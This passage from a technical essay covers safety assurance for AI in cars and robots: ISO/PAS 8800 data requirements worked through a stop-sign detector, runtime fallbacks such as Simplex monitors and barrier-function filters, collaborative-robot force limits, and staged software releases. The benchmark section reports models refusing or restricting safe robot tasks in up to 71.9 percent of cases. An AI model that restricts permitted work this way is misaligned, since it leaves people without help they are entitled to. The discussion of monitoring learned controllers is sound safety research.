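The team then refines the AI system's safety requirements and derives data requirements from them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) emphasises that ISO/PAS 8800 links the two in both directions. Developers can therefore see which safety requirement loses support if they delete the night-time pictures, and which data have to change if they tighten a safety requirement.

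If the finished system misses a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space, the team must report this to the vehicle engineers, who may add a second sensor or restrict where the car drives. Finally, the team writes an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system. ISO relies on a separate argument for each project because, in its view, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed general requirements.

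*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the process starts too late, because the process assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole car has already been divided into error rates for its AI components. The paper argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The objection seems right, because a data requirement can be no better justified than the error rate it is based on.

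ISO already lists the document for revision. Two parts of ISO's successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, became official projects on 7 October 2026. Part 1 covers concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements. ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a technical report begun in June 2026, may help with choosing error rates.

### The stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the process to a detector that finds road signs in camera pictures, draws a box around each sign and labels it. A separate decision component combines the detections from successive frames with other information, such as the car's position on a map, and decides whether to stop.

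The vehicle engineers first determine how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of stop signs it should encounter in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames show each sign, how many detections the decision component needs, and how far away the car must be to stop without braking hard. Hawkins arrives at three requirements, without publishing the number of tolerable misses or the calculation that leads from it to the first requirement:

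- The detector finds stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector correctly reports none in more than 99 percent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car doesn't obey a sign meant for another lane.

The original wording of the second requirement is ambiguous, because the 99 percent could also refer to the detector's confidence. On the reading given here, the requirement would still allow a false detection every ten seconds at ten frames a second. Waiting for several detections in a row, as with the emergency brake, would prevent most unnecessary stops if false detections were independent from frame to frame. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign can fool the detector in every frame.

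Next, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, that developers can use in training. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. He requires at least 0.90 for stop signs, and developers have to show that this threshold satisfies the original three requirements, which reaching 0.90 doesn't guarantee. A detector that finds stop signs in 90 percent of frames, with perfect boxes and no false detections, scores 0.90 but misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows. A threshold of 0.95 would ensure that some setting of the detector finds enough signs, though perhaps with too many false detections.

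The detector also has to reach this score in all the conditions of the operational design domain. A simplified table lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

### Checking the pictures

The data requirements follow from these conditions. All images must represent what the car's own camera will deliver, and all signs must be of kinds found on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. All types of sign must appear equally often, and the data must include every viable combination of the conditions in the table.

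Hawkins then checks a set of about 52,000 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes. The team removes signs that don't exist in Britain, merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed limit signs. The set has too few pictures with heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones made with generative AI. It also adds pictures with glare, made the same way, and pictures with fog, made with a simple mathematical model.

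The check on the camera is less convincing. The German pictures come from a different camera, which the team accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. But when Zhu and colleagues moved a vehicle detector to a car with different cameras, they had to adjust for height and optics before it worked at all well. Germany also drives on the right, so most signs in the pictures are on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain. The requirements cover which signs appear but not where they are, so a detector trained on these pictures may have learned to look for signs on the wrong side.

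There are too few pictures to cover every combination. The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign, which is more than the number of pictures. An equal share for stop signs would be about 1,200 pictures, fewer than one per combination. Even one picture per combination would be little evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 5 percent takes about 60 independent pictures without a miss, so doing this for every combination would take over 100,000 pictures of stop signs. Some combinations can't occur, but excluding them won't reduce the number needed by enough.

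Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as heavy rain with strong glare, which needs far fewer examples. This can leave out dangerous combinations of three. Hawkins gives the example of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and has the team add such cases after asking experts what is difficult for human drivers and earlier automated systems. That seems the most sensible approach, but completeness then depends on the experts' judgement.

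For the final verification, people who did not develop the model create a separate set of pictures, with more examples from the extremes of each condition. They are particularly concerned about fog, where the detector should be no worse than a competent human driver. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If that isn't enough, the developers can improve the model or ask the vehicle engineers to limit the car to lighter fog. Because 0.5 is an image-filter setting, somebody has to convert it into metres of visibility before it can be used to limit where the car drives.

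### What does 95 percent of frames guarantee?

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about six seconds. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 60 frames in that time. Suppose the car passes 1,000 stop signs and records 60,000 frames, and the detector misses the sign in 3,000 of them, exactly the permitted 5 percent.

If the detector misses three of the 60 frames for each of 1,000 stop signs, the decision component still receives 57 detections per sign, and the car stops every time. If the detector instead misses 50 of the signs in all of their frames, the total is still 3,000 missed frames, so the detector still meets the requirement. But the car drives past those 50 signs unless a map or another sensor reveals them.

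The difference lies in how strongly misses of the same sign go together. Let $q$ be the probability that the detector misses a particular sign in any one frame. It varies between signs, with an average of 0.05. If misses are independent once $q$ is given, the probability of missing a sign in all $n$ frames is the average of $q^n$, which lies within these bounds:

$$0.05^n\le\mathbb{E}[q^n]\le 0.05$$

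The lower bound, about 10⁻⁷⁸ for 60 frames, applies if all signs are equally hard to detect. The upper bound applies if the detector always detects 95 percent of signs and never detects the rest. The requirement permits any value between these bounds.

The next table models $q$ with a beta distribution, a common choice for such cases, and assumes that the car encounters 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles.

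| Correlation between misses of the same sign | Signs missed in all 60 frames | Signs missed per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 6 |
| 1 | 5% | 10 |

A high correlation is plausible, because a sign that is faded or half hidden by a tree stays that way throughout the approach. Late detections are also a problem, because the detector would meet the requirement even if it saw one sign in ten only during the last 40 metres. It would then miss half the frames for a tenth of the signs.

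The engineers could avoid this by writing the requirement per sign. If they tolerate one missed sign in 10,000 miles, and the car passes 200 signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 2,000. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, plus 10 metres to allow for delays. The requirement could read: "The component shall detect at least 1,999 of every 2,000 stop signs on the car's path, in three successive frames, before the car is within 40 metres." This version fits the original analysis better, since Hawkins also starts from the probability of missing a single sign.

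It is also harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, testers need about 6,000 different signs without a miss, whereas 6,000 frames might show only 100 signs. A rate per sign is also an average, so it does not show whether the detector misses the same sign every time. If the detector never recognises one particular faded sign, a commuter's car will miss it on every trip, as will every other car with the same detector. Developers therefore need to record which signs the detector missed, and where, as well as how many.

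Correlated frames can also spoil a test when developers split them between the training and test sets. ISO/PAS 8800 requires data sets to be independent, and Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of consecutive video frames that end up in both sets. The test then partly measures whether the model has memorized signs from the training set. Hawkins sets aside 20 percent of the images in each class for internal testing, which is safe only if all pictures of the same sign stay in the same set. Repeated locations can cause the same problem. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two mapping data sets in which cars had revisited the same locations for training and testing. When researchers separated the locations, measured performance dropped significantly.

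### Guidance on data safety and data quality

SCSC's guidance covers all kinds of safety-related data, from nautical charts to training pictures. Engineers first list the data a system uses, then ask what could go wrong if the data lost one of 23 properties, such as accuracy, timeliness or traceability. To do this systematically, they combine each property with prompts such as "partial loss" or "too late". They rate each risk by severity and likelihood, and that rating determines how much rigour the data need.

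When rating likelihood, engineers consider factors such as how directly an error could cause an accident and whether something else would detect it. They use the lowest rating that applies, which makes sense where one good safeguard is enough. For training pictures of stop signs, an engineer might count the map as a safeguard and lower the rating. But a temporary sign at roadworks won't be on the map, so it needs a separate assessment. The club does require a safeguard to be in place for the issue in question before it counts.

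The ISO/IEC 5259 series starts from data quality rather than from hazards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 2* (2024) keeps characteristics from older database standards, such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, and adds others that matter for learning, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 3* (2024) covers how to manage data quality and leaves detailed processes and metrics to the organisation.

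These measures give developers a common vocabulary, but the right target for each measure depends on the use. A balanced dataset has as many wildlife warnings as stop signs, although missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous. Hawkins wants balance in the training data but not in the verification data. Faulkner (2020) concludes in *Data, Data Everywhere* that quality measures alone cannot assure data safety. This is true for physical AI, because developers cannot determine how much distance a car needs to stop from any property of the pictures.

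### Which checks carry over

| Check | Customer table | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Source of an address | Camera, place and labeller behind each picture |
| Versioning | Table as it was on 1 March | Exact data behind each released model |
| Schema | Valid postcode | Valid image format and label, but not a representative scene |
| Accuracy | Address matches the customer's | Box encloses the whole sign, including hidden parts |
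| Completeness | No empty fields | Signs in all conditions of the operational design domain |
| Drift | Monthly totals | Changes within each condition, and single unfamiliar scenes |

Lineage and versioning transfer unchanged to physically acting AI, where they matter more. Suppose a labelling team spent a week mistakenly drawing boxes around only the visible parts of partly hidden signs. With good records, the developers can find every affected picture and every model trained on those pictures. Otherwise, they may have to check all 52,000 pictures and still not know which cars have the problem. SCSC therefore recommends formal change control for training data.

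Drift statistics need to be split into finer categories. If the share of driving in fog rises from 1 to 2 percent, the overall mix of pictures hardly changes, but the car faces twice as much fog. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend tracking performance separately for each type of scenario once labels are available. Until then, they suggest watching for indirect signs of change, such as falling model confidence or pictures unlike those in the training set.

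Completeness changes most, because developers have to judge it against the operational design domain instead of a schema. They can at least count the examples they have for each condition in the domain. If it includes driving at night, they can look for night-time pictures and, if they can't get enough, remove night driving from the domain. Faulkner extends the idea to individual sensors, each with its own acceptable conditions, and notes that these become harder to define once a system combines several sensors. But the domain only contains distinctions that somebody thought to make. If it has no entry for stop signs printed on the backs of lorries, a data set without any will count as complete.

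The problem is smaller for components with few inputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge a battery has left. Such models typically use a few measurements, such as voltage, current and temperature. Engineers can state the permitted range of each and check how densely the data cover the combinations, much as they would with a database. But a battery may behave differently at the same readings as it ages, so engineers also have to include its age and history when they define the input space.

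## What replaces human review and rollback when harm takes a second?

Even a detector trained on good data will sometimes be wrong, so engineers also need ways to limit harm while the machine is running. Human review and rollback, the usual remedies in information systems, both take time.

Statisticians call passing doubtful cases to a person the reject option. Suppose a mail-order company's fraud detector gives its preferred answer a probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $c_w$, and a manual check costs $c_r$. Referring the order to a person is worthwhile when

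$$(1-p)\,c_w>c_r$$

If a wrong answer costs 50 euros and a check costs 2 euros, the company should send a reviewer every order with $p$ below 96 percent. This rule assumes that $p$ is accurate and that waiting adds no cost beyond the reviewer's time.

On a motorway, waiting uses up road. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that starts braking after half a second, at 6 m/s², needs

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}=30\times 0.5+\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}=15+75=90\ \text{metres}$$

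to stop. If its sensors reliably detect obstacles from 100 metres, the braking distance leaves 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds, for detecting the obstacle, deciding what to do and applying the brakes. A remote operator who took five seconds to look at the picture would answer after the car had travelled 150 metres. Even an instant rollback wouldn't help, because the old software would take over a car with the same speed and the same distance to the obstacle.

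At half the speed, braking takes less than 19 metres, which leaves 5.4 seconds instead of 0.83. A car that slows down early therefore has more time to check again, and perhaps to ask a person. But it has to slow down before anyone knows whether there is a problem, so it needs a way to detect doubtful situations.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The obvious signal is the model's own confidence, but this can be most misleading where the car needs it most. Imagine a classifier that distinguishes lamp posts from pedestrians by height alone. Its training has produced this formula for the probability that an object $h$ metres tall is a lamp post:

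$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(h-3)}}$$

The formula gives a person 1.8 metres tall a 0.8 percent probability of being a lamp post, and a six-metre lamp post more than 99.99 percent. It gives somebody walking inside a five-metre carnival giant 99.97 percent, although no training picture contained anything similar. The reject option would not refer this case, because the object is far from the boundary between the two categories. Neural networks use many more features than height, but they can extrapolate in the same way.

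A novelty detector can fail too, as the National Academies explain. It compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of known objects, but networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. For example, a network that learned to tell lorries from cars by their shape may not represent whether the wheels are on the ground, so the detector could fail to flag an overturned lorry as unusual. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter later.

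Detecting when the car leaves its operational design domain is also difficult. If the system may drive only on motorways, in daylight and good weather, satellite positioning can establish the location, but recognising fog requires a camera and usually a learned model, which makes mistakes. Suppose the car checks once a minute and enters fog once in 1,000 minutes, and the detector catches 99 percent of fog but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of clear minutes. It will produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fog.

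How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does in response. Ten emergency stops in 17 hours of driving would be dangerous, but ten slight slowdowns would only be annoying. The Academies therefore recommend graded responses. At night, a car can turn up its headlights to see an object better. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a very large margin around it.

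### When stopping is not safe

If caution is not enough, the machine needs a safe state that it can enter after a fault, meaning a condition in which the remaining danger is acceptable. Switching off the power usually puts a factory press in a safe state. But a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for drivers who need about 90 metres to stop, and stopping an insulin pump can harm a patient.

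Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but it takes longer. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. During that time the car still needs steering, brakes, electrical power and enough perception to avoid other vehicles, so it can pull over safely only if the fault has left all of these working.

The right safe state can also depend on what has just happened. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner started to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after most faults, but here the fallback caused harm because it relied on the same misclassification.

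A similar problem arises when someone withdraws an industrial robot's permission to operate. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, since a movement can be safe and still be unauthorised. Stopping halfway through a physical action can also create risks. Suppose an arm has lifted a 20-kilogram casting over a conveyor when its authorisation ends. Cutting the power might drop the casting, and freezing the arm would leave the casting hanging above the people who come to investigate. An approved way to end the action might be to lower the casting slowly onto a marked surface, release it and then lock the arm.

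Some of these exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the PackML standard for packaging machines, the ISA-88 standard for batch processes, and the fail positions that valves move to when they lose power. He advises engineers to check that these cover every stage of the robot's work, and to test the robot by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved plan. But if the dangerous moment lasts half a second in a 20-second cycle, testers need about 120 random withdrawals for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once, so they should also target the moments they already consider awkward.

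Security and safety conflict most when the reason for withdrawal is a suspected break-in. A security team would want to lock the robot at once, while a safety engineer would want it to put down the casting first, which would let possibly compromised software move the arm for a few more seconds. Running this exit on a separate controller would ease the conflict. Gill-Lakhowal also wants a record of how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout the action.

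### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can build a fallback into the machine. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified one takes over when the system approaches the limits of safe operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. The design therefore serves much the same purpose as rollback, but it switches controllers before harm occurs.

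The Simplex architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller may be a neural network. The safe controller does something simple, such as braking to a halt. A safety monitor switches control between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), only the safe controller and the monitor have to ensure safety, so engineers can concentrate their proofs on those two parts.

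For the car above, the safe controller could brake at 6 m/s², and the monitor could check the situation ten times a second. The monitor must switch to the safe controller if waiting for the next check could leave too little room to brake. In that tenth of a second, the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s². The car would then travel about 3 metres and reach 30.3 m/s, from which braking takes 76.5 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at about 80 metres from a stationary obstacle, instead of the 75 metres needed to brake from the car's current speed, plus a margin for any delay in the brakes.

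Most of the difficulty lies in proving where the safe controller can still succeed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the size of this certified region limits how much freedom the complex controller has. If engineers can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking because the road might be wet, the braking distance grows from 75 to 112.5 metres, and the monitor will interrupt many harmless manoeuvres on dry roads. Jäger and colleagues propose using several safe controllers and having the system construct the certified region during operation to suit the current conditions. In their path-tracking tests on mobile robots, the design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. But on a road, a monitor that used a larger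 region for dry surfaces would need a reliable way to tell when the surface was dry.

Another attraction is that developers should be able to retrain the complex controller without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, argues that nobody had stated precisely when this holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions. Retraining could undermine the safety argument if engineers measured the monitor's error rate while the old controller was driving, because that rate reflects the situations the old controller led to. A new controller that drives closer to parked cars will put the monitor in different situations, where it may make more mistakes.

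### Limits computed from physics

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A safety filter instead changes the complex controller's command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. Engineers choose a function $B(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) gives the condition it must satisfy in every safe state:

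$$\max_{u\in U} D_xB(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ge-\alpha(B(x))$$

Here $u$ is the command, $U$ is the set of commands the machine can carry out, and $f(x,u)$ describes how the state changes. The left side is the highest rate of change of $B$ that any command can achieve. Engineers often choose $\alpha(B)=\gamma B$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. The filter then accepts only commands for which $B$ falls no faster than $\gamma B$ per second, so the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge of the safe region.

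Take a cart that moves towards a stationary person and must stay at least half a metre away. Let $x$ be the distance in metres and $u$ the cart's speed, which the controller can set directly. Then $B(x)=x-0.5$, the distance changes at the rate $-u$, and the condition becomes

$$-u\ge-\gamma(x-0.5)\quad\text{or}\quad u\le\gamma(x-0.5)$$

With $\gamma=1$ per second, the cart may approach at 2 m/s from 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away, and it must stand still at 0.5 metres. If a learned planner requests 1.5 m/s at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s, but it leaves a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged. If the person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, the limit falls by 1 m/s, and at a distance of 1 metre the cart would have to reverse. The formula above doesn't account for this because it assumes that only the command changes the state.

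A car can't set its speed directly, so its barrier function has to include the braking distance. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, engineers can use $B=d-v^2/(2a)$. The filter then limits the acceleration to

$$u\le a\left(\frac{\gamma B}{v}-1\right)$$

When a car travelling at 30 m/s is 100 metres from an obstacle and $a=6$, $B$ is 25 metres. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the car must already brake at 3.5 m/s². If $\gamma$ is 2, it may still accelerate at up to 4 m/s², but it will have to brake harder later. At 75 metres and the same speed, $B$ is zero and both settings require full braking.

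If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition at 75 metres. The car would still be travelling at about 44 km/h when it reached the obstacle. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For systems with linear dynamics, they derive ways to determine in advance the states in which a filter will always find a permitted command. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can also cause chattering, where the command switches rapidly back and forth.

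### Why two of everything may not help

A fallback needs working parts, so engineers duplicate the important ones, but a second copy of a neural network makes the same mistakes as the first. *GURU* reports that for conventional digital controls in the nuclear industry, the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

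Engineers have to decide in advance what the machine should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report a non-existent one every 100 hours. If the car brakes whenever either reports an obstacle, it misses one in a million, assuming the misses are independent, but brakes needlessly about every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both report one, needless braking almost disappears, but it misses about two obstacles in 1,000. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote reduces both misses and needless braking compared with a single sensor, though heavy spray may still affect all three.

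### Force and speed limits for robots near people

A robot that works beside people can't always avoid touching them, so engineers also limit how hard it can hit. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that defines ways for people and robots to work together and lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate.

One safeguard is to keep the robot far enough from people that it can stop before contact. If a person and a robot arm move towards each other at 1.6 m/s and 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm 0.3 metres. The arm must therefore start to react when the person is at least 1.1 metres away.

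Where contact is permitted, a simple model treats the body as a spring. If a robot with effective mass $m$ moves at speed $v$ and hits a body part that can't move away, the peak force is

$$F=v\sqrt{mk}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. For illustration, take a mass of 10 kilograms, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 200 newtons. The robot may then move at 0.28 m/s. If it picks up a 10-kilogram load, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s, so the controller has to know what the robot is carrying.

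The object's shape matters too. The same force applied to a hundredth of the area produces a hundred times the pressure, so a speed that is safe with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver. Engineers can calculate a safe speed in advance for an arm that always holds the same tool, but not for a household robot that may pick up anything in a kitchen. Larger robots can also exert more force, which makes limiting it harder. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit by a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, who alleged that its humanoids could generate more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

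### General-purpose models in robots

Developers increasingly control robots with general-purpose models that take in pictures and language and choose what to do next. These models come with filters against harmful text, but Feng and colleagues point out that the filters don't check whether a movement is possible or safe for the robot and its surroundings. The instruction "Put the pan on the table" contains nothing objectionable, but whether it is dangerous depends on how hot the pan is, whether a child is reaching for the table and how fast the robot's arm swings. Feng and colleagues want developers to check proposed actions against physical constraints as well as the meaning of the instruction.

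Researchers have begun to test whether models recognise such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark and steered models with written rules generated from real-world data. The best result agreed with the desired behaviour in 84.3 percent of cases.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) presented a second version, with scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals, such as that of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Given a written description, the three leading models at the time identified the likely injury in 92.3 percent of cases on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would make things safer, with a best score of 74 percent. Accuracy in recognising risks was 27 percent lower on videos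 than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent lower for GPT-5.

Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. That is respectable, since the test included videos on which human raters' answers had a standard deviation of up to a second, but a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 75 centimetres in 0.75 seconds. In another test, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight or a certain kind of gripper. They violated the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Giving models more time to reason improved the results, and smaller models generally scored lower. Both findings are a problem for robots, which need quick answers from models small enough to run on board.

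The models have since improved, but *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that they still often choose the wrong response. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of pictures. In each task, the model must choose whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counts as fully right only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step.

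| Model | Fully right, single pictures | Fully right, sequences | Safeguard missed, sequences | Needless restriction, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 10.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

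A missed safeguard means the model proceeded when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone. A needless restriction means it did anything other than proceed when the task was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful request in either part of the test, and GPT-6 Astra did so in at most about 1 percent of cases. Recognising bad intentions is therefore close to solved on this test, but handling an innocent task safely is not. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified that a task in a sequence needed precautions and why, its plan for carrying them out failed 27.1 percent of the time.

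Many of the best models' errors are needless caution, so their scores don't mean that they act dangerously 40 percent of the time. But a robot that keeps calling for help is of little use, and its owner may learn to approve every request without looking. Safety training eliminated Qwen3.5-4B's missed safeguards in the sequences, but the model then restricted almost three quarters of the safe tasks. The pictures come from a video generator, so the results may not carry over exactly to real kitchens.

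### Why 96 percent success is not a safety figure

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for robots, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports a 96 percent success rate and notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the trial's length.

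The figure depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists other success rates for the same model, including 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Small failure rates also add up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99 percent of the time.

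But a success rate of 96 or 99 percent doesn't measure danger. It counts a harmless mistake, such as putting a bracket in the wrong compartment, as a failure, and counts a correct delivery as a success even if the robot's elbow hits a worker on the way. A robot with a 96 percent success rate could also hit someone once in 10,000 picks, which at 2,000 picks a day means once every five days on average. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 picks without a blow, with people coming as close to the robot as they will in normal work. Measuring safety would require recording contacts, forces and near misses separately from completed tasks.

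### Can learned components stay outside the safety function?

Some engineers conclude that learned components should do the work but have no part in keeping people safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes this position for its least understood class of AI, and *GURU* reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. This is practical in a fenced factory cell, where a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever enters and a fixed program stops the arm regardless of the neural network's output.

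The objection is that a trusted controller also needs to know what to avoid, and every calculation above took the distance to the obstacle as given. On an open road, a scanner can detect that something is ahead, but a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag will cause rear-end collisions. Distance alone also cannot show that somebody at the kerb is about to step out. Only learned perception, despite its errors, can identify objects and anticipate pedestrians' movements well enough to be useful, so on this view the safety function has to include it.

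Supporters of separation can reply that geometric checks can handle more cases than the objection suggests. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the idea of a trusted backup to perception. Suppose a simple, verified detector finds any solid object within 40 metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within that distance from about 75 km/h. Up to that speed, it can avoid stationary objects even if the neural network misses them, but at higher speeds it depends on the network to detect them in time.

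That reply is persuasive for dangers that engineers can express as distance, speed or force. It doesn't work for a robot that hands a child a cup of hot coffee, gently and at a safe speed. To avoid that, the robot must recognise the coffee, the child and the danger, which no simple controller can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly treats verified limits during operation as a useful complement to testing and verification, because realistic learned systems still can't be verified completely.

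Google's robots combine the two approaches. Google's 2025 announcement in Japanese, *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, explains that the general-purpose model can work with separate safety controllers built for each type of robot. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that a 2026 model also detects when a person is close and stops the robot until the area is clear. A scanner with a fixed program could also detect this danger, because it depends on distance. The learned model is most useful for stopping the robot earlier, for instance when a child is running towards it from across the room.

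## Can cars be updated the way websites are?

A safety monitor can limit the damage from a mistake, but the mistake will recur until developers change the software that causes it. A website's developers can often make that change the same afternoon. Carmakers can now send new software over a network to cars already in use (an over-the-air update), so in principle they could fix mistakes just as quickly.

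### How websites release software

With continuous integration, developers merge small changes into a shared program many times a day, and a server builds and tests the program after each one. With continuous delivery, they also keep every version that passes ready for release. A new version might go to 1 percent of visitors first, then to 10 percent, then to everyone. Live dashboards compare error messages, loading times and sales between the old and new versions. If the new version does worse, the developers roll back to the old one, often within minutes.

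An A/B test uses the same machinery to find out which version is better. Suppose 5 percent of an online shop's visitors buy something, and the developers hope that a new page will raise this to 5.2 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{16\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.002^2}=190{,}000$$

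visitors, where $p$ is the present share of buyers and $\delta$ is the hoped-for difference. A shop with a million visitors a day has enough after about nine hours.

Such trials suit websites because a worse page does little harm, most failures show up quickly, and the developers can reverse most of them.

### Rare faults in a small release

Imagine a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that drives $M=450{,}000$ miles a day, and a new version with a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles. If a share $s$ of the fleet runs the new version for $d$ days, and the fault appears at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing it at least once is

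$$1-e^{-\lambda sMd}$$

The chance of noticing the fault in a release to 1 percent of the fleet for a week is 27 percent. The developers would probably see nothing and extend the release to every car, and the fault would then appear four or five times a day. If the new version instead had a fault that injured someone once in 10 million miles, the chance of noticing it in the small release would be 0.3 percent. In the full fleet, it would injure someone about every 22 days.

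A staged release is still worthwhile because it limits how many more events follow the first. Suppose the engineers need eight weeks to diagnose and fix the more common fault. In that time, the full fleet would produce about 250 more events, while 1 percent of the fleet would produce two or three.

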